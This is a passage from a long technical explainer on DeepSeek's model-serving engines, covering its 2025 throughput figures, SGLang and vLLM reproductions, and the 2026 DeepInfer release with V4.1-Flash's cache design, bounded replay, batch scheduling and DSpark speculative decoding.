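Between noon on 27 February and noon on 28 February, Beijing time, the service processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. It reused KV caches stored on disk for 342 billion of the input tokens, or 56.3%. DeepSeek reported an average of 73,700 input tokens a second, including cache hits, for each machine doing prefill, and 14,800 output tokens a second for each machine doing decode. Without the cache hits, which prefill can skip, the input rate was about 32,200 tokens a second.

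These rates are lower than what the machines could do at full load. At the reported rates, the day's input would keep 95 machines busy all day and the output another 131. The unrounded figures add up to about 227, and DeepSeek reported an average of 226.75 machines in use, so it probably calculated the rates by dividing the day's tokens by the machine time, which would include periods when machines had few requests. The service used 278 machines at its busiest, and at night DeepSeek moved some of them to research and training.

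DeepSeek also said it served the models at the same precision it had used in training, with 8-bit matrix multiplication and 16-bit attention, rather than lowering the precision to save money.

### The April 2025 note

Some weeks later, DeepSeek considered publishing the engine itself. In April 2025 DeepSeek explained what it had decided in a note called *The Path to Open-Sourcing the DeepSeek Inference Engine*. Despite the title, the decision was to keep the engine private. DeepSeek gave three reasons:

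- The engine came from an early copy of vLLM, more than a year old, which DeepSeek had changed so heavily for its own models that others would find it hard to extend.
- It depended on DeepSeek's internal infrastructure, including the tools that manage its cluster, and would need major changes before anyone else could run it.
- DeepSeek described itself as a small research team that did not have enough people to maintain a large open-source project.

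The first reason, that DeepSeek's copy of vLLM had diverged from the original, became stronger with time. While DeepSeek was adapting its copy, vLLM's developers were replacing the original engine. In December 2025 they reported that they had removed the last of its code, so DeepSeek's copy was by then based on a program they had abandoned. The second reason, that the software depended on DeepSeek's own infrastructure, fits the overview, since a service that returns machines to researchers every night needs software that controls the whole cluster. The third reason was the work of maintaining a public release. vLLM's developers counted more than 950 changes to its code in a single month, from a project with 1,969 contributors, and DeepSeek could hardly have kept pace with that while also developing models.

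These are reasons against maintaining a product, but none of them would have prevented DeepSeek from posting the code as it stood for others to read. Engineers trying to rebuild the system would have learned a good deal from code that worked only on DeepSeek's cluster.

DeepSeek offered instead to work with existing open-source projects. It would turn reusable parts of the engine into independent libraries and share its design improvements and implementation details. It also promised to coordinate with those projects and with hardware makers before each new model so that outsiders could run the model at full performance on the day of its release, which the industry calls day-0 support.

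### SGLang rebuilds the system

On 5 May 2025, nine weeks after the overview, the SGLang team published its version, the deployment on 12 H100 machines described earlier. According to LMSYS, the team used DeepEP, DeepGEMM and EPLB, copied DeepSeek's method of splitting each batch into two halves, and kept the same 32 spare places for experts. It ran prefill on four machines, as DeepSeek did, and decode on nine, half of DeepSeek's 18.

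The team had to solve several problems that DeepSeek's description did not cover. Handling two half-batches tends to duplicate code, so the team wrote the code as if for one half-batch and marked points where it pauses to let the other run. DeepEP's high-throughput dispatch makes the main processor wait until the chip has received the number of incoming tokens. Unless the engine has already given the chip other work, the chip sits idle during this wait. In prefill, tokens arrived from DeepEP in a different order from the one DeepGEMM needs, so the team wrote a kernel to rearrange them, following an example from LightLLM, another open-source project. Engineers from Nvidia and LinkedIn helped with other parts of the work.

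On the same hardware, DeepSeek's design was up to 3.3 times faster in prefill and 5.2 times faster in decode than SGLang's simpler method, which splits the model's matrices over groups of 16 chips.

It is harder to tell whether the team had caught up with DeepSeek. The figures for input and output tokens a second per machine come from quite different conditions:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
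| DeepSeek's service, without cache hits | 32,200 | 14,800 |
| Estimate from DeepSeek's published recordings | 62,713 | 18,598 |
| SGLang, as measured | 50,302 | 22,282 |
| SGLang, with simulated conditions | 59,337 | 17,373 |

SGLang's measured speeds are well above those of DeepSeek's real service, but the service had quiet periods and had to handle whatever its users sent. The SGLang team tested prefill and decode separately, assuming each time that the other stage could always keep up. The two set-ups needed 13 machines in total, one more than the team had, so they could not have run together. The team also tuned the placement of experts to the same kind of text it used in the test.

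DeepSeek's recordings are a fairer comparison because it made them under controlled conditions. With 4,096-token prompts, SGLang's prefill was 20% slower than DeepSeek's in the recordings. When the team simulated perfectly balanced experts, the gap shrank to 5–6%, which suggests that most of the difference came from how evenly the tokens were spread across the experts.

The headline decode figure of 22,282 tokens a second is for caches of 2,000 tokens, less than half the average length in DeepSeek's service. It also leaves out speculative decoding, which slows attention because the model checks more than one token per request. SGLang could not yet fully combine speculative decoding with the rest of its system, so the team simulated it by adding dummy kernels to make attention take as long as in DeepSeek's recordings and assuming that 70% of the proposed tokens would be correct. At a cache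 length of 4,000 tokens, the simulation gave 17,373 tokens a second, 6.6% below DeepSeek. This result is plausible, but it depends on the 70% assumption.

SGLang would also have been slower for each user. In the headline test, each chip handled 256 requests, about three times as many as in DeepSeek's service. A new token appeared roughly every 100 milliseconds, or 10 a second for each user, which is half the rate DeepSeek's users received. The first token took two to five seconds. LMSYS estimated the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged. At 22,282 tokens a second, this works out at $2 an hour for each chip in the decode group. The estimate excludes the cost of prefill and assumes that the batches are always full.

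The team's tests of DeepSeek's individual methods are probably more reliable than the overall comparison, because both sides of each test ran on SGLang. Alternating between half-batches increased prefill throughput by 27% to 35%. In decode, it increased throughput by 25.5% with 256 tokens per chip but reduced it by 27% with 32, because halving a small batch makes the kernels inefficient. An operator with little traffic would therefore do better without this part of DeepSeek's design.

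EPLB made prefill 1.49 times as fast and decode 2.54 times as fast. In SGLang's later test on only 16 chips, it added at most 15%. Some of the larger gain must come from tuning the placement to the test data, but LMSYS's simulations also show the work becoming more uneven as the number of machines grows.

### vLLM catches up

vLLM, the project from which DeepSeek had taken its original code, needed longer. After SGLang's result, a user asked on the project's forum whether it had similar plans. In the thread, *Will vLLM follow-up DeepSeek's inference system*, a participant replied that vLLM was "in the final stretch" of combining expert parallelism with separate prefill and decode.

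In December 2025, vLLM published results for Nvidia's H200, which reads memory 43% faster than the H800. Engineers from Meta and Nvidia followed in February 2026 with results for the newer GB200, which vLLM also published. SGLang had already tried that chip in June 2025, as described in LMSYS Org's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025). All of these figures are for DeepSeek-V3, R1 or close relatives:

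| Engine | Date of result | Chip | Output tokens a second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | February 2025 | H800 | 1,850 |
| SGLang | May 2025 | H100 | 2,785 |
| SGLang | June 2025 | GB200 | 7,583 |
| vLLM | December 2025 | H200 | 2,200 |
| vLLM | February 2026 | GB200 | 10,100 |

The table can't be used to rank the engines, because the text lengths and loads differ and only DeepSeek's figure comes from a public service. vLLM's H200 result, up from about 1,500 in earlier tests, came from a cluster set up to resemble a real service. So by the end of 2025, an operator could download an engine that probably ran DeepSeek's models about as efficiently as DeepSeek had in February. Much of the gain on the GB200 comes from the chip, which reads memory at 8 trillion bytes a second, compared with the H200's 4.8 trillion. The GB200 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which vLLM used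 for the experts.

vLLM's developers are specific about what they took from DeepSeek. They credit it with the method of alternating half-batches and with the rules EPLB uses to place experts. They also integrated DeepEP and made DeepGEMM the default for matrix multiplication. They trace the separation of prefill and decode to DistServe, a 2024 paper from Hao AI Lab, and not to DeepSeek. On the GB200 they departed from DeepSeek's plan and ran prefill on groups of just two chips. Two of these chips can already process a batch large enough to keep their arithmetic units busy, and a smaller group spends less time exchanging tokens. To make room, vLLM moved some of the experts' parameters to the main processor's memory and fetched each layer's shortly before the chip needed them. DeepSeek's groups of 32 and 144 were a solution for the H800.

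By May 2026 the cloud company DigitalOcean had used vLLM to serve DeepSeek-V3.2 at 230 tokens a second per user, which vLLM's developers described as more than four times the speed of most providers. With few users, the chips had been spending most of their time starting kernels rather than running them. The developers merged small operations, which reduced the number of kernels per layer from about 33 towards 10. On four GB200s, this raised the speed for a single user from 85.8 to 109.3 tokens a second.

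vLLM concluded that the best performance no longer requires a proprietary engine. For the speed a single user sees, that is a fair reading of the benchmark. DeepSeek had optimized for something else, the number of tokens it could get out of each chip. In one of vLLM's own tests, eight B300 chips served one user at 234 tokens a second, or 29 per chip. No company could serve a free chatbot to millions of people that way.

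### Support for later models

DeepSeek largely kept its promise of early cooperation. vLLM could run the experimental version of DeepSeek-V3.2 on the day it came out, 29 September 2025. The model's sparse attention uses an indexer that scores all earlier tokens and selects 2,048 of them. vLLM (2025) used DeepSeek's DeepGEMM kernels for the indexer and its FlashMLA kernels for the attention itself. For the selection step, vLLM's developers used one of DeepSeek's TileLang kernels as a reference. They thanked DeepSeek for "open-sourcing this model, techniques, and kernels". SGLang supported V4 on launch day in April 2026, according to LMSYS Org (2026).

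Launch-day support did not always meet DeepSeek's goal of full performance. When V3.2's experimental version came out, vLLM's developers were still fixing a bug in expert parallelism and checking the model's accuracy. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* reports that in later tests on Nvidia's GB300, V3.2 processed 7,360 input tokens a second per chip, while the older R1 processed 22,476. The two tests used different settings, and the developers were not aiming for top speed, but they acknowledged that V3.2 still had "significant room for improvement".

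V4 was even harder to support, and the difficulty was in memory management, which DeepSeek's libraries don't cover. Some of its layers compress the KV cache by a factor of 4 and others by a factor of 128, and the model also keeps an uncompressed cache of the most recent 128 tokens. An engine has to store all of these together without wasting memory. vLLM's developers used FlashMLA for the attention calculation but designed the memory management themselves, fitting five kinds of cache into blocks of three sizes. At the time, they were still working on adding a new DeepGEMM kernel for the experts.

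SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracked V4's performance from its release, wrote that engineers spent thousands of hours tuning the model and that most of their improvements went into SGLang and vLLM. DeepSeek already had its own engine for the same models, so much of this work must have duplicated what its engineers had done. The same kind of work began again in September 2026, when LMSYS Org published *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026). Forty days after that post, DeepSeek published DeepInfer and, Global Times reported, said it would also release the inference code for its future models there.

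## How DeepInfer runs the model

DeepSeek built DeepInfer around a single model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and much of the code makes sense only if you know that model's design. When it announced the model on 10 September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) called it the smallest in a new architecture family and said it had designed the architecture to scale to larger models. DeepInfer will therefore probably have to run larger models from that family soon. Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技, points out in *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账* that the code would be hard to reuse for a model with differently organised experts, another kind of attention or other number formats. According to Riley, DeepInfer runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Huawei's Ascend 950, but not on Hopper, the generation for which DeepSeek wrote most of its 2025 libraries.

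The engine's origins are less specific to DeepSeek, since DeepInfer draws on vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's inference engine, TensorRT-LLM.

### Half the layers for input

DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash for agents, programs in which a model works through a long task by calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. After each call, the agent sends the tool's result to the model as new input, so the service spends a lot of its time on prefill. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes how the company made prefill more efficient.

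The model has 40 layers. DeepSeek calls the first 20 the encoder and the last 20 the decoder. In an ordinary model, each layer calculates its keys and values from the output of the layer below, so prefill has to run every layer to fill the KV cache. In V4.1-Flash, the decoder's keys and values for long-range attention all come from the output of layer 20. If H₂₀ is that output and W is a matrix of trained parameters, the cache entries are simply

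C = H₂₀ W.

Prefill can therefore stop after the encoder for nearly all of the prompt, and one more multiplication fills the decoder's long-range cache. During decode, each new token goes through all 40 layers. As a result, the model uses about 8 billion of its 552 billion parameters per input token and 16 billion per output token. Each layer has one shared expert and 384 routed experts, of which a token uses six.

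Another 196 billion parameters are in lookup tables, which DeepSeek calls Engram. The model turns the last two, three or four tokens of the text into row numbers and adds information from those rows to its calculation in two of the layers. The row numbers depend only on the text, so an engine can work out in advance which rows it will need and fetch them from a machine's main memory while the chip computes the first layer, instead of storing the tables on the chip.

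DeepSeek changed at least one part of the model to suit a kernel. Most language models pass one list of numbers per token from layer to layer, but DeepSeek's V4 models pass four and mix them in proportions calculated from the lists themselves. With V4, the chip had to read the lists once to calculate the proportions and again to mix them. V4.1-Flash uses the proportions from the previous step, so a single kernel can do both while reading the lists only once. For n lists of d numbers, this reduces memory traffic per token at each step from (4n + 4)d numbers to (2n + 2)d. With four lists of 5,120 numbers, it falls from 102,400 to 51,200. DeepSeek reports a negligible loss in the model's performance.

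### Two kinds of cache

Every layer of V4.1-Flash attends to the most recent 128 tokens (sliding-window attention, or SWA). All layers except the first two also attend to 512 entries chosen from the whole text. The engine has to manage a separate cache for each kind of attention. The local cache never covers more than 128 tokens, while the global cache grows with the text.

DeepSeek made the global cache small mainly by having layers share it. Of the 38 layers that use it, only four calculate entries of their own. Three of these are in the encoder, where each supplies a group of six layers and combines every two tokens into one entry. The fourth supplies the whole decoder, with one entry per token. An entry consists of 512 numbers at half a byte each plus 32 bytes of scale factors, or 288 bytes. The indexer, the part that chooses the 512 entries, needs a short key for each one, which takes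 another 68 bytes. The total per token is

3 × 356 / 2 + 356 = 890 bytes,

which is exactly the figure DeepSeek gives. DeepSeek-V3 needed 70 KB. A text of 128,000 tokens now takes up 114 MB instead of 9 GB, and V4-Flash, the previous model, needed about four times as much as V4.1-Flash.

The memory saving in V4.1-Flash comes from sharing, combining tokens and the half-byte numbers. The split into encoder and decoder reduces calculation but not memory. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, shows that in the general form of the design each decoder layer still has its own key and value matrices, so the cache is as large as an ordinary model's.

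Choosing 512 entries from a very long text takes a lot of computation, because the indexer has to score every candidate. Thirty of the 40 layers avoid this by reusing an earlier layer's choice. In the decoder, the first layer scores the whole text, chooses its own entries and marks up to 2,048 promising blocks of eight positions. Four later layers make fresh choices, but only from those 16,384 positions, which are less than 2% of a million-token text. DeepSeek calculates that one new token requires only a quarter more arithmetic with a text of a million tokens than with one of 4,000.

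The local cache has a fixed size and uses one byte per number, since DeepSeek found it more sensitive to rounding. If its entries also have 512 numbers, the encoder's 20 layers need about 1.3 MB for it, whatever the length of the text. That is as much as the global cache of nearly 1,500 tokens, so it adds little for a long document but a lot for a short exchange in a chat. DeepSeek's V4 service saved a local cache at the end of each prompt and each answer. These took up almost half of its stored cache and were useful only for a few minutes, while the user was still in the conversation. With V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek stopped putting them in long-term storage, so it needed a way to replace the missing ones with little computation.

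### SWA Bounded Replay

DeepSeek's method for this is SWA Bounded Replay. DeepSeek's technical report describes two versions: the decoder version runs at every prefill, and the encoder version runs only when the local cache is missing. Press accounts differ because they cover different versions. Riley describes the decoder version, which runs the last 128 tokens of each prompt through the decoder layers. 卜's *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, describes the encoder version, a remedy for cache misses.

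The decoder version lets prefill stop after layer 20. The decoder's global entries come from the encoder, but each decoder layer calculates its local entries from its own input, and the first steps of decode need those local entries. To calculate them exactly, the engine would have to go back 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens, because the top layer looks at 128 tokens, each of which depends on 128 earlier tokens in the layer below, and so on down through 20 layers. Bounded replay runs only the last 128 tokens through the decoder and ignores local context from before that point.

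The next table compares the work in two situations, counting one token passing through one layer as one unit. It leaves out the extra computation that attention needs over longer contexts.

| | 8,000-token prompt, nothing cached | 200 new tokens in a long, cached conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with 40 layers | 320,000 | 8,000 |
| Encoder and decoder, exact replay | 211,200 | 55,200 |
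| Encoder and decoder, bounded replay | 162,560 | 6,560 |

For the long prompt, bounded replay cuts the work roughly in half, which fits DeepSeek's statement that it nearly halves prefill. For the short message, the new architecture with exact replay would need about seven times as much calculation as an ordinary model. Agents send many short messages, so the design depends on the approximation being good enough.

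DeepSeek says that decoder replay has a negligible effect on the quality of answers. There is some reason to expect this. DeepSeek cites earlier research showing that sliding-window layers use far less context in practice than they could in theory. The replayed tokens can also still attend to the whole text through the global cache. In addition, DeepSeek simulated decoder replay during the later stages of training, so the model could adapt to it.

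The encoder version handles a user who returns after, say, ten minutes, when the conversation's global cache is still in storage but its local cache is gone. The engine runs the last 128 tokens of the conversation through the encoder together with the new message. It keeps the stored global entries for the old tokens and calculates only their local ones. A 200-token message then takes as much encoder work as a 328-token one. DeepSeek had considered exact recovery for V4 and found it too resource-intensive in production. 卜 reports that local caches stay in memory for about 180 seconds and are still there for more than 98% of requests, so few requests need this version.

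### Preparing the next batch early

In a simple engine, the main processor and the chip take turns during decode, so the chip is idle while the processor prepares the next pass. This happens thousands of times in a long answer. If each pass takes the chip 20 milliseconds and the processor 4, the chip is idle for a sixth of the time.

DeepInfer overlaps the two jobs with what its code calls a Zero-Overhead Batch Scheduler. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, a paper from DeepSeek and Peking University, cite SGLang's developers among the sources of the idea. Leiphone traces how DeepInfer does it:

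1. While the chip runs pass N, the processor puts together the batch for pass N + 1 and can already place some of that work in the chip's queue.
2. In the same period, the processor reads the tokens from an earlier pass and updates those requests.
3. When pass N ends, the chip can go straight on to pass N + 1. Markers in the queue make sure that no operation starts before the results it depends on are ready.

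In the example, a pass now takes 20 milliseconds instead of 24. If the processor needed 25 milliseconds, the chip would still wait five milliseconds, so Leiphone regards zero overhead as a target rather than a guarantee. The first pass has no earlier results to read, and after the last pass the engine runs a "flush" to collect the remaining results.

The processor prepares pass N + 1 before pass N has finished, so it is working with out-of-date information. This would be manageable if every unfinished answer grew by exactly one token per pass, as it does without speculative decoding, but speculative decoding makes the growth vary.

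If a request has 1,000 tokens in its cache and pass N checks three drafts, the chip processes the latest token of the answer and the three drafts, and adds all four to the cache. Afterwards, 1,001 entries are valid if the model rejects every draft, and 1,004 if it accepts all three. The processor has to continue before this number is known, but if it uses the wrong number, attention in the next pass will cover the wrong part of the cache and the new tokens will get the wrong positions in the text.

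DeepInfer's answer is to plan for the largest possible number and correct it later. It keeps a count of tokens in flight, meaning those it has sent to the chip but not yet settled. Here the count is four. The processor adds it to the 1,000 and reserves enough cache memory for every draft to succeed. Suppose that the model in fact accepts one draft:

| | Entries the processor plans for | Valid entries |
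|---|---|---|
| Before pass N | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After pass N | 1,004 | 1,002 |
| After pass N + 1, with three more drafts | 1,008 | 1,003 to 1,006 |

The chip makes the correction itself at the start of pass N + 1, without first sending anything back to the processor. It has to find the right result, because the order of requests may have changed. If our request was fifth in the last batch and an earlier one has finished, ours may now be fourth. DeepInfer therefore sends a map with each batch, which here links place four to the old place five. New requests get a special mark instead. A small kernel uses the map to look up our request's result, finds that one draft succeeded, and sets the starting length to 1,002.

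This also works well with the recorded sequences of operations described earlier for DeepGEMM. DeepInfer records the operations for the reserved maximum length and supplies the valid length separately.

An engine that takes turns would free our request's cache as soon as the processor read the result of pass N and found the answer complete. In DeepInfer, pass N + 1 may already be running with the request still in it, and if another user's request got the same memory, the chip could mix up the two. DeepInfer therefore puts the memory on a waiting list and releases it at a later, fixed point in the cycle. If the chip is still copying data, the engine first checks that the copy is complete. When the engine suspends a request to make room for others, results from a pass that began before the suspension can still arrive. DeepInfer must not use them to update the request's length, or the cache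 would be wrong when the request resumes.

### Keeping many chips in step

The chips in an expert group must all run the same stage at the same time, because each waits for tokens from all the others. If one chip began a prefill while the rest continued decoding, their exchanges would no longer match. DeepSeek's own service avoids this problem by running prefill and decode on separate machines. But the published code also contains an engine that runs both, and its chips must switch between the two stages together.

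Leiphone describes the procedure as a vote with two possible rules. Under the rule ALL, the group switches to prefill only when all the chips concerned are ready for one. Under ANY, a few chips with waiting prompts are enough. If three chips in a group of 64 have received new prompts, ANY gets those users their first token sooner, but the other 61 chips have no prompts to process and their users' answers pause. ALL avoids that waste but leaves the three users waiting. DeepInfer sets a separate interval for each rule so that the group doesn't switch back and forth too often.

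The vote doesn't guarantee that any chip can run prefill, because a chip may have a prompt in its queue but no cache memory left for it, or no free place in its batch. After the vote, each chip therefore tries to assemble a prefill batch, and the group checks again. If no chip has assembled one, they all return to decode. If some have, the others run an empty prefill pass to keep the exchanges in the right order. The main processors can pass these messages among themselves, so the chips don't have to interrupt their calculations.

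The size of the group depends on the stage. DeepSeek recommends spreading the experts over two to eight chips for prefill (EP2 to EP8) and 64 to 128 for decode (EP64 to EP128). Since each token uses six of 384 experts, an expert receives on average one sixty-fourth of the group's tokens. Here is what that means if each chip has 4,000 prompt tokens in prefill, or 100 requests in decode with one token each:

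| | Tokens per pass | Tokens per expert | Experts on each chip, per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, EP8 | 32,000 | 500 | 48 |
| Decode, EP8 | 800 | 12.5 | 48 |
| Decode, EP64 | 6,400 | 100 | 6 |
| Decode, EP128 | 12,800 | 200 | 3 |

In prefill, a group of eight chips is enough to give each expert plenty of tokens. But in decode, each chip in a group that size would have to read the weights of 48 experts per layer, and each expert would process only about a dozen tokens.

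According to 卜, DeepSeek runs prefill on ordinary eight-chip machines and decode on "supernodes", which are large sets of closely connected chips. A prefill group then fits inside one machine and never has to use the slower network between machines. So DeepSeek's prefill groups have shrunk since early 2025, as vLLM's did on newer chips, while DeepSeek's decode groups are nearly as large as they were then.

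### DSpark

DeepInfer gets more than one token from most decode passes by using DSpark, DeepSeek's version of speculative decoding. DeepSeek had used DSpark to serve the V4 models for months before it published DeepInfer. Cheng and colleagues describe DSpark in detail.

The check leaves each possible text exactly as likely as it would be without drafts. If the draft model gave a token a probability of 0.8 and the main model gives it 0.6, the engine keeps it with probability 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If the main model's probability is higher, the engine always keeps the token. At the first rejection, the engine discards the remaining drafts and the main model supplies the next token, so every pass yields at least one token.

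A draft model can write its tokens one at a time, which is slow but keeps them consistent, or all at once, which is faster but can produce words that don't fit together. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a model that considers both "of course" and "no problem" likely replies. If it picks each word separately, it may propose "of problem". In their chat tests with the small model Qwen3-4B, the main model accepted the first token from DFlash, which drafts all its tokens at once, 72% of the time. By the seventh token the rate had fallen to 63%, even when all the earlier tokens were right. For Eagle3, which drafts one token at a time, the rate rose from 53% to 74%. Eagle3 starts lower because it has to be a smaller network to be fast enough.

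DSpark combines the two. Three small layers prepare predictions for five positions in a single pass. A very light extra step then adjusts each prediction in order, based on the token just before it, so "of" makes "course" more likely and "problem" less likely. On Qwen3-4B, with seven drafts, DSpark averaged 3.5 tokens per pass for chat and 5.6 for mathematics, compared with 3.0 and 4.8 for DFlash.

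Longer drafts do not always help, because a rejected token takes a place in the batch that another user's token could have filled. DeepSeek had used only one drafted token per pass in its service because always checking three or five reduced total throughput when the system was busy.

DSpark's second part decides how many drafts are worth checking. For each draft, it estimates the chance that the main model will accept it if all the earlier ones pass. Multiplying these gives the chance that a draft survives:

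| Draft | Chance if the earlier ones pass | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The scheduler lines up the drafts of all requests by their chance of surviving and looks for the cut-off that maximises

expected tokens per pass × passes per second.

It takes the second factor from a table of measurements that the engine makes when it starts up. Suppose the current batch should yield 200 tokens. On a busy system, one more draft might make the pass 0.2% longer, which is equivalent to losing 200 × 0.002 = 0.4 tokens. Only the first three drafts in the table are expected to add at least that many. On a quiet system, the same draft might make the pass only 0.02% longer, equivalent to losing 0.04 tokens, and the engine would check all five.

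This works only if the estimates match actual survival rates, so that half of the drafts given an estimate of 0.5 survive. The raw estimates were too optimistic, with an average error of 3% to 8%. Cheng and colleagues reduced the error to about 1% by adjusting the estimates against known results.

DSpark also has to work with the asynchronous scheduler, which needs the size of the next batch before the current pass has finished. DeepSeek therefore set the total number of drafts using estimates from two passes earlier, then filled those places with the drafts that look best now. The total may be slightly off, but using older estimates also keeps the model's output probabilities correct. If the engine used a draft token itself in deciding how many drafts to check, it would favour some tokens over others and distort the output. Estimates from two passes earlier cannot contain information about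 that token.

DeepSeek's figures for the resulting gain differ widely because they compare different things. Cheng and colleagues report that users of V4-Flash received text 60% to 85% faster than with the old single draft, at the same total throughput. They also mention a 661% increase in throughput at 120 tokens a second per user, but play it down because the old method could barely reach that speed. For DeepInfer, Riley cites a much smaller estimate from DeepSeek, a throughput gain of 4% to 7% from checking about 30% fewer drafts. 卜 gives a gain of 6% over always checking five. The last two figures probably both measure the benefit of choosing which drafts to check, whereas the 60% to 85% also includes the benefit of having five good drafts.

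Checking 30% fewer drafts brings a gain of only about 6% because much of the work remains. With 3.5 drafts instead of five, the chips process 4.5 tokens per request instead of six, but they still have to read the experts' parameters and the caches. Some of the skipped drafts would also have been right. Drafting takes as much work as before, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. The draft model still produces five tokens when a passage is hard to predict, and most of that work is wasted.

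### Structured and repeatable output

DeepInfer can force an answer into a given format, which matters when another program has to read it. According to 卜, the operator can specify the format as a JSON Schema, a standard way to describe a data structure, or as a regular expression, a pattern for text. Engines usually enforce the format by ruling out, at each step, every token that would break it. If the format calls for a number, the model can only choose among digits and the few other characters that may appear in one.

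DeepInfer also has a mode for batch-invariant inference, according to PyTorchKR's *DeepInfer* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. The same prompt can produce different answers even if the engine always picks the most likely token. Chips round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum, and kernels often use a different order for a different batch size. One user's answer can then depend on how many other people are using the service. Batch-invariant kernels keep the order fixed, which usually makes them slower. Developers need repeatable outputs to reproduce a fault or compare two versions of a program. Riley reports that DeepInfer has two features for keeping outputs identical from run to run, and that both work only on Nvidia's chips.

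Fixed kernels alone would not make results exactly repeatable in a service that also uses the encoder version of bounded replay. DeepSeek notes that the replayed entries are approximate and depend on where the cached part of the prompt ends. Two users could send the same text and get slightly different calculations if one had been away for ten minutes and the cached part of that user's prompt ended at a different point.

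## What the DeepInfer release leaves out

The engine DeepSeek published does offline inference, in which an operator gives it a set of prompts, such as 10,000 contracts to summarise, and collects the answers when they are ready. That is enough for testing a model, producing training data or working through an archive. DeepSeek's own service is online. Requests arrive at any moment, users expect an answer within seconds, and many requests continue a conversation that began hours or days earlier.

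To build such a service around DeepInfer, an operator has to add three things, which 腾讯科技 lists from DeepSeek's documentation:

- a system that stores KV caches and finds them again when a user returns
- software that runs image processing, prefill and decode on separate machines and hands each request from one to the next
- a load balancer that shares out requests among several copies of the model

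Riley reports that DeepSeek explained its cache management and load balancing in a post on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, but did not release the code for either. Yet DeepSeek's announcement, carried by Global Times, referred to "fully open-sourced models, operator libraries, and inference frameworks", which is accurate only if a framework means the engine alone.

### The cache store

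According to 卜, DeepSeek stores the model's global and local caches quite differently:

| | Global cache | Local cache |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 3FS, on separate storage machines | Memory of the machines that run the model |
| Retention | Three days for agents, seven for the chatbot | About 180 seconds |
| If it is missing | Prefill has to process the text again | The engine replays the last 128 tokens |

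The 3FS store holds about 100 PiB, or 113 million GB. At peak, DeepSeek reads 10 TiB a second from it and writes about 850 GiB a second. The local cache can be short-lived because most requests in an active conversation come soon after the previous one.

Suppose that a programming agent has a prompt of 98,000 tokens, made up of instructions and code files. Its global cache takes up

98,000 × 890 bytes ≈ 87 MB.

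DeepSeek-V3 would have needed about 6.9 GB. 3FS can deliver 87 MB in about two milliseconds at the 40 GiB per second that DeepSeek reported for a single machine in 2025. Recomputing the cache would take about 1,570 trillion operations (98,000 tokens × 8 billion parameters × 2), not counting attention. An H100 running at its theoretical peak would need 0.8 seconds to do them.

DeepSeek charges far less for input found in the cache. Franzen (2026), in a VentureBeat article on the model's launch, gives off-peak rates per million tokens of $0.003 for cached input, $0.15 for other input and $0.60 for output. Peak rates are twice as high. If our agent calls a tool, sends back the 1,000-token result with the 98,000 tokens already in its prompt and receives 200 tokens in reply, a thousand such calls cost $0.56 off-peak when the old tokens are cached and $14.97 when they are not. A host that runs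 DeepInfer without a cache store has to process 99,000 input tokens per call instead of 1,000, so it could hardly match DeepSeek's price for this kind of customer.

At 890 bytes per token, the 100 PiB store can hold about 126 trillion tokens, fewer than the 155 trillion that DeepSeek's cluster processes in a day. DeepSeek can keep caches for three days only because most of those tokens are already in the store. Even if all the traffic came from agents, the service could add at most 42 trillion tokens a day to the store, or 27% of the total. At least 73% must therefore come from the cache, if DeepSeek applies its retention periods to all of the traffic. The cache's share was 44% in the day of traffic that DeepSeek described in 2025.

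DeepSeek says that V4.1-Flash needs an eighth of the SSD storage that the previous generation did, which makes it much cheaper to keep caches for a long time. The saving comes from a smaller global cache and from no longer storing local caches. DeepSeek deletes agents' caches sooner than chat caches, perhaps because agents produce far more text. 腾讯科技 reports that DeepSeek still advises operators to keep caches for at least 72 hours, but the release includes no software for doing so.

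They can store the caches in 3FS, since DeepSeek's *open infra index* lists cache lookups among its uses. The release leaves out the program that decides which caches to keep, records where each one is and loads it before prefill begins. This program has to fit the model closely. In V4.1-Flash's encoder, for example, the global cache has one entry for every two tokens, and LMSYS Org points out that the engine must keep an incomplete pair from one decode pass to the next. A text of 98,001 tokens makes 49,000 entries with one token left over, and if the engine loses that token, the next entry will be wrong.

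Developers of other engines have built their own cache stores. vLLM (2026) uses Mooncake Store, an open-source program that pools memory from many machines so that one engine can reuse a cache that another has computed. SGLang's *DeepSeek-V4.1* offers a choice between Mooncake and HiCache, which keeps caches in the machine's main memory. vLLM's engineers have also tested simpler storage with V4.1-Flash on four H200 chips. They reloaded caches three times from main memory and three times from files after restarting the server, and each time the model gave the same answer as before. The test was small and required a bug fix in vLLM first, but it shows that software DeepSeek did not write can store and reload the model's unusual cache.

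In vLLM's settings for large GB300 clusters, each prefill chip has 80 GiB of main memory for old caches, enough for at most 1,000 prompts like our agent's. DeepSeek's 100 PiB store could hold about 1.3 billion. An operator with a few thousand customers doesn't need that much space, but with 80 GiB per chip, a customer's cache may be deleted before they come back the next morning.

### Separate machines and several copies

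Less is missing from the release for running prefill and decode on separate machines. Riley cites DeepSeek's statement that most of the work inside the engine is already in place. The operator has to supply the coordination around it. For each request, a program must choose a prefill machine, wait while it processes the new text, find a decode group with free memory, send the cache there and then release the memory on the prefill machine. V4.1-Flash also accepts images, which DeepSeek converts on a third set of machines into a form the language model can use.

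The small cache also makes the transfer to the decode group faster. Over a network that carries 50 GB a second, our agent's 87 MB take less than two milliseconds, while DeepSeek-V3's 6.9 GB would have taken nearly 140.

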